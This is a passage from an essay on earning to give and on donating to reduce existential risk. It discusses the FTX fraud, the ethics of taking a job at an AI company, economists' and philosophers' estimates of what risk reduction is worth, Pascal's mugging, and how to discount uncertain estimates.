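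Bankman-Fried told customers their money was safe while he moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda. He spent it on property, political contributions and investments, according to the appeal judges quoted in the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

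On appeal, Sam Bankman-Fried complained that the trial judge had not let him present evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually get their money back. The court rejected this argument in June 2026. The judges held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, however strongly he believed he might return it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

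Recipients of his donations lost money as well. FTX's bankruptcy estate sought to recover grants for its creditors. In 2023, Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

MacAskill's argument does not excuse Bankman-Fried's fraud, because no one else would have taken the deposits if he had left them alone. He also harmed customers directly, by spending their money, rather than as a side effect of his work. 80,000 Hours now lists fraud committed while earning to give among the actions it rules out, and it mentions his case.

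But his way of thinking about risk may be connected to earning to give. Exame reports that in a 2022 interview he said he would risk the end of the world on a coin toss if winning would do twice as much good as losing would do harm, and would keep playing. The chance of surviving ten such tosses is 1 in 1,024. Most people become cautious as they get richer, because another million dollars would do little for them. Someone who plans to give all their money away has less reason to be cautious, and may be tempted to take risks that customers or creditors never agreed to.

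An honest donor can still learn from the case. Charities may have to return money they have already received, so they need to know where it came from. The scandal also makes damage to a movement's reputation seem more plausible than the side effects that Williams mocked. But it doesn't show how often people who earn to give commit fraud, and a salaried programmer has far fewer opportunities to commit it than the owner of an exchange.

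### Working for an AI company

Suppose the engineer, who wants her donations to reduce the risk from AI, now gets an offer from a company that builds advanced AI. Her work might speed up the development of dangerous systems while her money pays for research on making them safe. Taking the job lowers the risk only if her donations reduce it by more than her work increases it.

One way to compare the two is to measure both in days of safety research. Let D be her yearly donation and F the amount that everyone together spends on safety research in a year. If her money is as useful as the average dollar, it buys 365 × D/F days of the whole field's work. Let a be the number of days by which a year of her work brings dangerous AI closer, and f the share of that which would have happened without her. If each day of acceleration costs the field a day of research, the job lowers the risk when

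365 × D/F > (1 − f) × a.

Suppose F is $200 million. Her $120,000 then buys 0.22 days of research, or a little over five hours. Suppose also that the company brings dangerous AI 100 days closer for each year it operates, and that it has 1,000 technical staff, so an average employee accounts for 0.1 days. These numbers are all invented, but they show how much depends on who takes the job:

| Situation | Days of acceleration she adds | Days of research she buys | Balance |
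|---|---|---|---|
| Average employee; the runner-up would do 90% as much | 0.01 | 0.22 | +0.21 |
| Average employee; the post would stay empty | 0.10 | 0.22 | +0.12 |
| Exceptional researcher who accounts for 5 days; the runner-up would do half as much | 2.50 | 0.22 | −2.28 |
| The same researcher, donating $2 million a year | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.15 |

An ordinary employee who donates a lot can do more good than harm, but an outstanding one may do more damage than even a generous donation repairs. Companies tend to pay most to the people who speed up their work most, so D and a usually rise together. An AI company differs in this way from the trading firm, where being good at the job has little to do with the risk she is trying to reduce.

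The calculation also omits some effects. Faster progress leaves governments less time to write rules and may push rival companies to hurry. But some jobs at AI companies barely speed up progress, and employees who work on safeguards might reduce the risk directly.

People who defend these jobs can use MacAskill's petrochemical example. Almost everyone bears the risk of extinction, just as almost everyone bears some of the harm from carbon dioxide. If the engineer's donations reduce the risk by more than her work increases it, nearly everyone is safer than if she had not taken the job. This defense does not work for the wheat trader, because some of the people she hurts get nothing in return. A careful employee might also notice dangers that others ignore, and could argue against a reckless release or report it.

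Anthropic has defended its own existence with a similar argument, that if other companies will build powerful AI anyway, it is better to have developers who worry about safety among the leaders. The argument has the same weakness as in Sophie's case, on a larger scale. A strong new competitor does not simply take another company's place, and may speed up the whole industry. Someone who believes that the company makes its rivals safer could reasonably assign a negative value to *a*, and would then think the engineer should take the job even if she donated nothing.

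Critics can argue that if AI companies pay extraordinary amounts because they struggle to find good people, their best recruits are hard to replace, so f is low for the people who could donate most. The example of the ten poisoners is also relevant, because an employee may add only a few minutes to the danger but is knowingly taking part in a joint project that she thinks could kill everyone. And unlike the traders on the other side of the engineer's deals, the public has not agreed to bear the risk.

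80,000 Hours' tests do not settle the matter. In the first row of the table, the benefit is about 22 times the harm. That is far more than the 2 to 5 times that may be enough when the harm is a side effect, but less than the 100 times at which the benefits plausibly outweigh other moral objections, so the public's lack of consent still counts against the job. The ratio is also much less certain than the one for donations to fight malaria, because both the benefit and the harm are guesses.

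The engineer is badly placed to make those guesses. If the company pays her partly in shares, both her wealth and her future donations depend on its success, which gives her an incentive to believe that its work is safe. The groups she funds may also find it harder to criticise her employer. If she opposes what the company is doing, she is in George's position. MacAskill could tell her that she really cares about reducing the risk and that her reluctance to work there is a mistake, but the strength of that reply depends on how accurate her estimate of the sum is.

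She also has another option, which George did not. If the AI company would let her donate $200,000 a year and the trading firm $120,000, only the extra $80,000 counts in favour of the AI company. With the figures above, that buys about three and a half hours of research. She should turn the job down if she expects a year of her work, compared with a year of the runner-up's, to bring dangerous AI closer by more than that.

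## What a small reduction in existential risk is worth

Premise 3 is that a small reduction in existential risk is worth a great deal. A simple way to test this is to count only the people extinction would kill and ignore the future generations it would prevent.

Suppose $1 billion of research lowers the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that would avert 80,000 expected deaths, at $12,500 each. At the same rate, the engineer's $120,000 a year would avert between nine and ten expected deaths. The 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, because nobody knows what $1 billion of research would achieve.

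Governments are willing to pay far more than this to prevent a death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a life at $14.2 million, more than a thousand times what the research costs per expected death prevented. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would pay $14.2 million in total to prevent one expected death.

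A donor can save a life for much less than the most a government will spend to save one. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists four programmes, including malaria nets and vitamin A supplements, that save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. The imaginary research would cost two to four times as much per life. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects that money to save about 86,000 lives. This is slightly more than the research would save, for less than half the money.

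The comparison can also run backwards, from each standard to the cut in risk that $1 billion would have to buy:

| Standard | Cut in this century's risk that $1 billion must buy |
|---|---|
| $14.2 million per life, counting everyone | 1 in 114 million |
| $14.2 million per life, counting only 330 million Americans | 1 in 4.7 million |
| $5,500 per life, GiveWell's dearest top charity | 1 in 44,000 |
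| $3,500 per life, GiveWell's cheapest top charity | 1 in 28,000 |

The assumed cut of 1 in 100,000 easily passes both government standards but falls short of GiveWell's. Counting years of life instead of lives would increase the shortfall, because malaria mostly kills young children, who have more years ahead than the average person.

If extinction came in 2090, most of its victims would be people who have not been born yet. They would be alive by then, so counting the loss of their lives requires no view on whether it is good to bring people into existence.

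### The case for government spending

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

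They then estimate that a ten-year package of measures for the United States would cost less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, through better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a national version of the wastewater monitoring that Jeff Kaufman left Google to work on. They allow up to $10 billion each for reducing nuclear risk and for AI safety and governance.

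Shulman and Thornley assume that the package lowers the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation was then using, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount that benefit by 7% a year. The discounted benefit is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

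These are cautious figures. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and with more typical values for a life and for the discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. But the size of the cut is a judgement. They defend the lower figure by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The package would still break even if the true figure were about one in 1,600.

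The pandemic measures have firmer support. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. This argument holds even if no pandemic could kill 5 billion people.

A programme can be an excellent use of taxes but a poor use of a donation. Worldwide, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million expected lives, so the package costs up to $80,000 per life, around 15 to 23 times what GiveWell's charities need to save one. On Shulman and Thornley's best guess, it costs up to $16,000 per life, still about three to five times as much as GiveWell's charities. The cheapest parts of the package may do better than the average. A donor could also do better by paying for advocacy. If $1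 million of lobbying persuaded a government to spend an extra $1 billion on the package, the donor would save lives at $80 each, ignoring any good the government would otherwise have done with the money.

### Economists' models of AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (Jones, 2025) first compares AI with the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI higher than 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

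How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years, and it gives no weight to future generations. Half of this risk would remain however much was spent, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the optimal amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Also valuing one future generation, as large as the present one, raises the optimal amount to 29.5%.

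Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or the money did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the central case, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, return about 40 cents of benefit each. The cause seems to be mismatched units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which measures spending against ten years of income but values a life in single years of consumption. With matching units, the best level of spending in the central case would be zero.

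This does not refute the case for spending, because Jones's central case rests on a very pessimistic assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. It implies that the first $1 billion of American spending would cut the risk by about 1 in 8 million. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure is equivalent to 1 in 400,000 per $1 billion, and their best guess to 1 in 80,000. The important disagreement is therefore over how much each dollar reduces the risk, which neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley measured.

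In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study a different trade-off. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity.) They ask how large a risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for faster economic growth. The planner can keep growth at 1.75% a year or hand control to an AI that might raise it to 30% but might also kill everyone at once.

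The answer depends almost entirely on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, θ, in the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where C is consumption. When θ is 1, the function becomes the logarithm of C, so getting richer always helps. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would then accept a 45% chance of extinction. When θ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit falls to 0.28%. When θ is 2, it is about 0.001%.

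The limit falls so sharply because utility has a ceiling whenever θ is above 1. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that, when θ is 1.5, people today already have about 99.5% of the maximum utility that consumption could give them. Unlimited wealth could add only the remaining 0.5%, so it is not worth a 0.5% risk of losing everything.

They also calculate that, even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. But the 87.5% figure assumes the risk is removed completely, which no donor can achieve. Even a planner who would give up almost anything for complete safety should not fund research that doesn't reduce the risk.

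### Adding future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everybody would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Measured by deaths alone, it would be only about 1% worse.

Bostrom estimated the size of this loss in 2013. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) sets out his calculation before criticising it. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the chance of losing them by one in 100 million is then worth 100 million lives. Bostrom regarded this estimate as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

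Hilary Greaves and MacAskill built a broader case for strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important choices. Their argument depends on three claims: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. They estimated that early asteroid detection saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each.

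With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the hypothetical $1 billion of research would save 100 billion expected lives, at one cent each rather than $12,500. But a far smaller future would be enough for the research to compete with GiveWell's charities. It would match them if extinction prevented between 10 billion and 21 billion future lives, in addition to ending the 8 billion present ones. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, that is 80 to 160 years of births.

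Counting future lives can also justify too much spending, a problem Shulman and Thornley call overshooting. If 10¹⁶ future lives each counted as much as a present one, the US government should pay $142 billion to cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. A government that accepted this reasoning would have to cut pensions, medical care and the arts to pay for ever smaller gains in safety, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would achieve almost as much. They would have governments spend only what citizens are willing to pay on things that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

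The engineer is a private donor and doesn't need voters' consent, so overshooting is less of an obstacle for her. It matters more in her case whether humanity would actually get the long future that Bostrom counts in his calculation.

### If later centuries stay dangerous

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that more good lives make the world better. He objects that preventing extinction this century does little good if humanity dies out in the next.

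In *High risk, low reward*, he uses a simple model in which each century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

When the risk per century, r, is small, the expected future is about 1/r centuries. A risk of 0.1% gives 999 expected centuries, but a risk of 20%, close to several well-known estimates for this century, gives only four.

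Preventing an extinction that would have happened this century saves the present century as well as the expected later ones, which makes 1/r centuries in all. If research lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, it has a probability f × r of preventing extinction, so its value is

f × r × (v/r) = f × v.

Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it is worth only one century.

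The engineer can apply this model to the $1 billion of research. Suppose each century contains 10 billion lives of 100 years. With a constant risk of 20% per century, extinction would prevent an expected 5 × 10 billion = 50 billion lives, so cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. With a constant risk of 2%, the same cut saves 5 million lives at $200 each. On Thorstad's most pessimistic assumption, the research therefore costs 200,000 times as much per life as on Bostrom's, but still slightly less than GiveWell's charities. If $1 billion bought only Shulman and Thornley's cautious 1 in 400,000, the cost at 20% risk would rise to $8,000 per life, more than GiveWell's charities need to save one.

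The model implies, oddly, that the higher people think extinction risk will be in every century, the less they should value a reduction of any fixed size, because the future they are protecting is shorter.

Thorstad tries several assumptions that might support the large estimates, but none gives a value close to millions of centuries. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century, measured at the present century's value. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Reducing the risk by a tenth in every century, not just this one, is worth five-ninths of a century.

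He also objects that Bostrom makes the required cut sound small. Bostrom's one in 100 million refers to the chance of surviving all 10 million centuries. If the risk is constant, even that chance requires a risk below about two in a million per century. If the present risk is 15% to 20%, it would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000 and stay that low.

Thorstad then applies his criticism to a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. Under the most alarming of their three models, this cost $0.125–$5 per year of life saved. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. When Thorstad added a 20% risk per century from all causes, the cost rose to $50–$200. When he also assumed that the spending reduced biological risk for only one century, it rose to $250–$1,000.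 Under another of their models, the cost rose from $18–$50 to $35,000–$100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so many of the corrected figures would still justify public spending.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that Bostrom assumed a steady population of a billion, while standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below that. Fewer lives would then be at stake, even if humanity survived just as long.

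### If the danger is temporary

The main reply is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy itself and learning to control that power. If humanity gets through this period, later centuries could be very safe, so surviving the present century would be worth far more.

Thorstad's model can include this possibility. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards. The value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, then depends on how long the danger lasts:

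| Length of the dangerous period | Value of the cut, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 |
| 2 centuries | 16 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
| Forever | 0.1 |

A small reduction in existential risk is worth 200 times more if the danger ends after one century than if it never ends. A long dangerous period removes most of the gain, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

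Thorstad thinks the evidence for a short time of perils is weak. Supporters of the idea need to explain why risk would fall and stay low while technology keeps advancing. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell offer one possible explanation, in work discussed by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk could then rise at first and later decline. That decline would require countries to cooperate, because each would prefer that others pay for safety. Safety measures would also have to keep working against dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

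Thorstad's critics do not have to prove that the danger will end. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a billion years of survival a very high or very low probability. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and a 90% chance that it lasts forever. The cut from 20% to 18% is then worth 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 1.7 centuries, about 17 times its value under constant danger, and nearly all of that value comes from the 10% chance that the danger ends.

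The same reply points out that estimates of the risk differ widely. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity an expected 1,000 years, and a risk of 0.01% gives it 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, more than five times what Stern's figure implies. Thorstad's formula is therefore the biggest problem for people who are confident that the risk is high and will stay high. Everyone else has to decide how much to rely on the more hopeful possibilities, which gets harder as those possibilities become less likely.

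### Whether it matters that people are never born

Some philosophers reject extending the case for reducing existential risk from present people to future people. Jan Narveson and Johann Frick have defended neutrality, the view that we have reason to make people's lives go well but no similar reason to create more people with good lives. On this view, if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they are not deprived of anything and failing to create them wrongs no one.

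On this view, the deaths of living people are as bad as before, so the research again costs $12,500 per life. Arguments about how long humanity might survive then make no difference. A follower of Narveson could support all the spending Shulman and Thornley propose on present people's behalf and still give her own money to malaria charities.

Neutrality fits the common belief that a couple who choose not to have children harm nobody. It is harder to reconcile with another common belief, that it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer. If a terrible life counts against creating someone, a defender of neutrality has to explain why a good life does not count in favour.

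The philosopher John Broome identified a further difficulty with the view that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. On this view, having no child is exactly as good as having a child with a good life, and exactly as good as having the same child with an even better life. The two outcomes with a child should then be equally good, but the child is better off in one of them. Defenders can reply that some outcomes cannot be ranked precisely against each other, though they then need another way to choose between them.

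People who accept neutrality may still think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. It would end every culture and leave unfinished the projects that many generations had worked on. These losses do not depend on the interests of people who never exist, but nobody has a good way to convert them into a number of lives.

If the engineer is unsure whether creating people matters, she could count each future life as a fraction of a present one. If she expects a constant existential risk of 20% per century, the research matches GiveWell's charities when that fraction is between about a quarter and a half. If she expects 2%, the fraction only needs to be between 2% and 4%.

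## Small chances, unreliable estimates and cautious donors

Premise 4 is that the estimates are good enough to act on. The engineer assumes that $1 billion of research lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to the money, her $120,000 has about a 1 in 830 million chance of preventing extinction. She might distrust this figure because it is so small, but the more serious problem is that nobody has measured it.

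### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for a problem in which a stranger asks for five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers to harm a huge number of people. He is almost certainly lying, but he can name a number so large that even a minute chance he is telling the truth makes the expected harm worse than losing five dollars. Anyone who always multiplies the probability by the stakes would have to pay him and anyone else who made the same threat.

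The journalist Dylan Matthews used the problem to criticize donors to AI safety in a Vox article, partly reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021). He imagined a wizard who demands $10 for a spell to prevent human extinction. If 10⁵² future people are at stake, a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that the wizard is honest makes the spell worth 10³² expected lives. Matthews wrote that supporters of AI safety had often defended it to him with this kind of argument. He also objected that the argument depends on distinguishing a 1 in 10¹⁷ reduction in risk from one dozens of orders of magnitude smaller, which nobody can do. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that the AI risk movement seldom uses this argument and does not depend on it.

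Many sensible decisions involve small probabilities. Drivers wear seat belts even though they will almost certainly not crash on any given trip. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would bring benefits worth $100 to each of 300 million people. Her vote is worth $3,000 to the country in expectation. Her chance is small because she is one voter among many. A million extra votes might well change the result, whereas a million extra payments to the mugger would still achieve nothing.

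The engineer's donation is partly like a vote. It would take about 8,300 donors like her to provide the $1 billion, so her own chance of making a difference is small mostly because she shares the cost with others. The 1 in 100,000 chance that the research as a whole prevents extinction still needs evidence. If the risk of extinction this century is 10%, the research would have to remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. This is a modest claim for $1 billion of work, but it isn't backed by statistics the way the benefit of wearing a seat belt is. Her donation is closer to a vote if she thinks the field as a whole has a reasonable chance of helping, but she has accepted the mugger's argument if she thinks the research is almost certainly useless and gives only because the stakes are so high.

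### What it costs to refuse long shots

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that ignoring very small probabilities, as a donor might want to do, is harder than it sounds. In its example, a dying man has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1%, so the man accepts every time. After 50,000 exchanges he has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of winning, and he soon dies.

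Beckstead and Thomas call a person "reckless" if he will give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. A "timid" person eventually refuses a slightly lower chance of winning, however much the prize grows. Anyone who is neither must accept that every option in a series can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

Timidity often comes from believing that value has an upper limit, and this belief has strange results. If 10¹⁰ years of happy life come very close to the limit, a timid person prefers a coin toss between 10¹⁰ happy years and one hour of misery to a toss between 10⁸⁰ happy years and two hours of misery, because the extra hour of misery matters more to him than all the extra happy years. The value of helping a billion poor people could also depend on how much good had already happened in other galaxies.

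A rule that ignores chances below a fixed threshold has a different problem. If the threshold is one in a million, the $1 billion of research counts, because its chance of success is 1 in 100,000, but each of the 8,300 donations that pay for it adds too small a chance to count.

Recklessness also has problems. A reckless person who prefers an infinite benefit to a finite one must prefer any chance of the infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas also construct a gamble that a reckless person must value more than any prize it could yield.

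*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for accepting recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. In Wilkinson's example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or pay for research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Most people would save the person, but he thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism may have to rank two donations differently because of uncertainty about what happened in ancient Egypt, which neither donation can affect.

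The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we only live once, so we make too few decisions for long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that the fate of the world depends on decisions by countless people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will eventually succeed. This reply is good when the gambles are independent, but weaker when they all depend on the same fact. If physics rules out the future lives in his example, every donor will fail, however many there are.

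Philosophers have not settled the matter. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends his argument against later objections. Christian Tarsney thinks sceptics should adopt a middle position, in which some of these gambles have no definite ranking, according to the *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. The engineer doesn't need to take a side if she has good evidence that research on her chosen risk has a moderate chance of success.

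### Shrinking an unreliable estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky offered a different answer to the mugger. He accepted that donors should try to do the most good in expectation, but he objected to taking a rough guess at the expected value literally. For example, someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should not let the child drown just because she guesses that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If donors relied on such guesses, charities would also have a reason to hide details that might lower an impressive estimate.

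Karnofsky illustrated the solution with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The second beer ranks higher despite its lower average because it has many more reviews.

For charities, the average score becomes a "prior", which describes how much good a donor expects actions to do before seeing a particular estimate. Karnofsky used a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If an estimate X has an error with standard deviation s, its adjusted value is

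X / (1 + s²).

An estimate of 100 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 1. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 100 shrinks to about 0.1, so the larger estimate ends up with the smaller adjusted value. If the error is as large as the estimate, the adjusted value is X / (1 + X²), and the mugger weakens his case whenever he names a bigger number.

In 2013 Muehlhauser's charity, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, paid for a detailed reply. It argued that Karnofsky's result depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible before any evidence is considered. Only one value in tens of thousands is more than four standard deviations above the average, and only one in hundreds of billions is more than seven above it. Carl Shulman, the co-author of the case for government spending, had pointed out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds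 of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones, so a prior that treats such differences as nearly impossible is too confident.

The choice of prior makes a large difference. A Cauchy distribution has a single peak like a bell curve but gives extreme values a much higher probability. The table compares Karnofsky's prior with a Cauchy prior that is also centred on 0 and has half its values between −1 and 1:

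| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value, bell curve | Adjusted value, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 979 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

With the Cauchy prior, an estimate barely changes if its error is only a tenth of its size. If the error is as large as the estimate, the estimate still shrinks to about 1, whatever number the mugger names. Both priors therefore protect donors from claims with almost no evidence, but only the bell curve also rejects well-supported claims of very large effects.

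Karnofsky answered that he had meant to rule out only charities whose case rested on enormous stakes alone, not all existential-risk charities, and he believed the respondent agreed. He also suspected that people who cite enormous stakes overlook the indirect benefits of ordinary charity.

Donors also risk counting the same doubt twice if they lower an estimate because it looks too good to be true when the researcher has already lowered it for that reason.

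A simpler approach is to ask how likely the engineer's estimate has to be. Suppose the research either works as well as she assumed or does nothing. GiveWell's charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500, so the research matches them under these conditions:

| What she assumes about the future | Cost per life if the estimate is right | Chance it must have of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | $12,500 | Cannot match them |
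| Constant 20% risk per century | $2,000 | 36% to 57% |
| Constant 2% risk per century | $200 | 3.6% to 5.7% |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives | $0.01 | 1 in 550,000 to 1 in 350,000 |

In the last case, she can believe that the research is almost certainly useless and still choose it over malaria nets, which is the problem of Pascal's mugging again. With a constant risk of 2%, the estimate must have roughly a 1 in 20 chance of being right for the research to be the better choice, and evidence about the research could plausibly show whether it does.

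By some estimates, existential-risk research would be a better use of donations than other charities even if only present people counted. At a Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon estimated that research on AI risk saved eight expected lives per dollar. If her estimate had only about a 1 in 28,000 chance of being right, the research would still match GiveWell's most cost-effective charity. But the estimate relied on a long chain of guesses, and Karnofsky thought donors should adjust such figures downward.

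### John Baez's career choice

In 2011 the mathematician John Baez published an interview with Yudkowsky about what Baez should do with his life. Baez had decided to give up research on subjects such as quantum gravity and wanted to do something about the mass extinction of species. He asked whether advanced AI might arrive too late to help.

Yudkowsky told Baez to consider how much was at stake, how much difference one more person would make, and what he was unusually good at. He also warned Baez not to judge the scale of a problem by his feelings. In one survey, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky thought the difference between saving 80% and 95% of species was small compared with whether intelligent life had a future. Conservation also had huge numbers of researchers and billions of dollars, while hardly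 anyone was working on the danger from AI. He thought it was "perfectly respectable" for someone to work extra hours and donate the money instead.

Baez called this "ably argued" but was not fully persuaded. In a later online discussion, he said he might prefer a high chance of doing a little good, such as by teaching mathematics, to a tiny chance of preventing a hostile AI from taking over the world. He had also argued that expected values matter most when someone makes the same small bet repeatedly, and that caution may be wise with a large bet that cannot be repeated.

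Other participants answered with expected-utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. Such a person can still be cautious about money, because a second million dollars can add less utility than the first. But utility already includes that caution, so being cautious about utility as well makes no sense, even for a single bet.

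*On expected utility, part 2* shows how someone with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Before a coin toss, she pays a dollar to exchange one lottery ticket for another. If the coin lands heads, she pays another dollar to change back, so she has spent two dollars and holds her original ticket.

Baez replied that the theorem's conditions do not hold when someone chooses a career. People changing careers can't list all their options, and they don't have the time or information to rank the ones they know about. A critic answered that unknown options should not affect the choice between two known ones, and asked how Baez could justify choosing either of those two if he could not rank them.

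Baez was right that the theorem does not apply to someone who cannot rank the options. The theorem also does not require him to value a thousand lives a thousand times as much as one, since utility can rise more slowly than the number of lives saved. But if utility levels off completely, he has to accept the problems of timidity. And having only one life is not by itself a reason to value each additional life saved less than the one before.

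The choice also depends on what he wants to be cautious about. Teaching is better if he wants to be fairly sure that he personally does some good. But if he wants to protect the world from terrible outcomes, caution may be a reason to work on preventing extinction, much as it is a reason to buy fire insurance. Baez later said the interview had helped persuade him not to become a conventional environmentalist and to look for new work that used his mathematics.

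### Whether to spread donations

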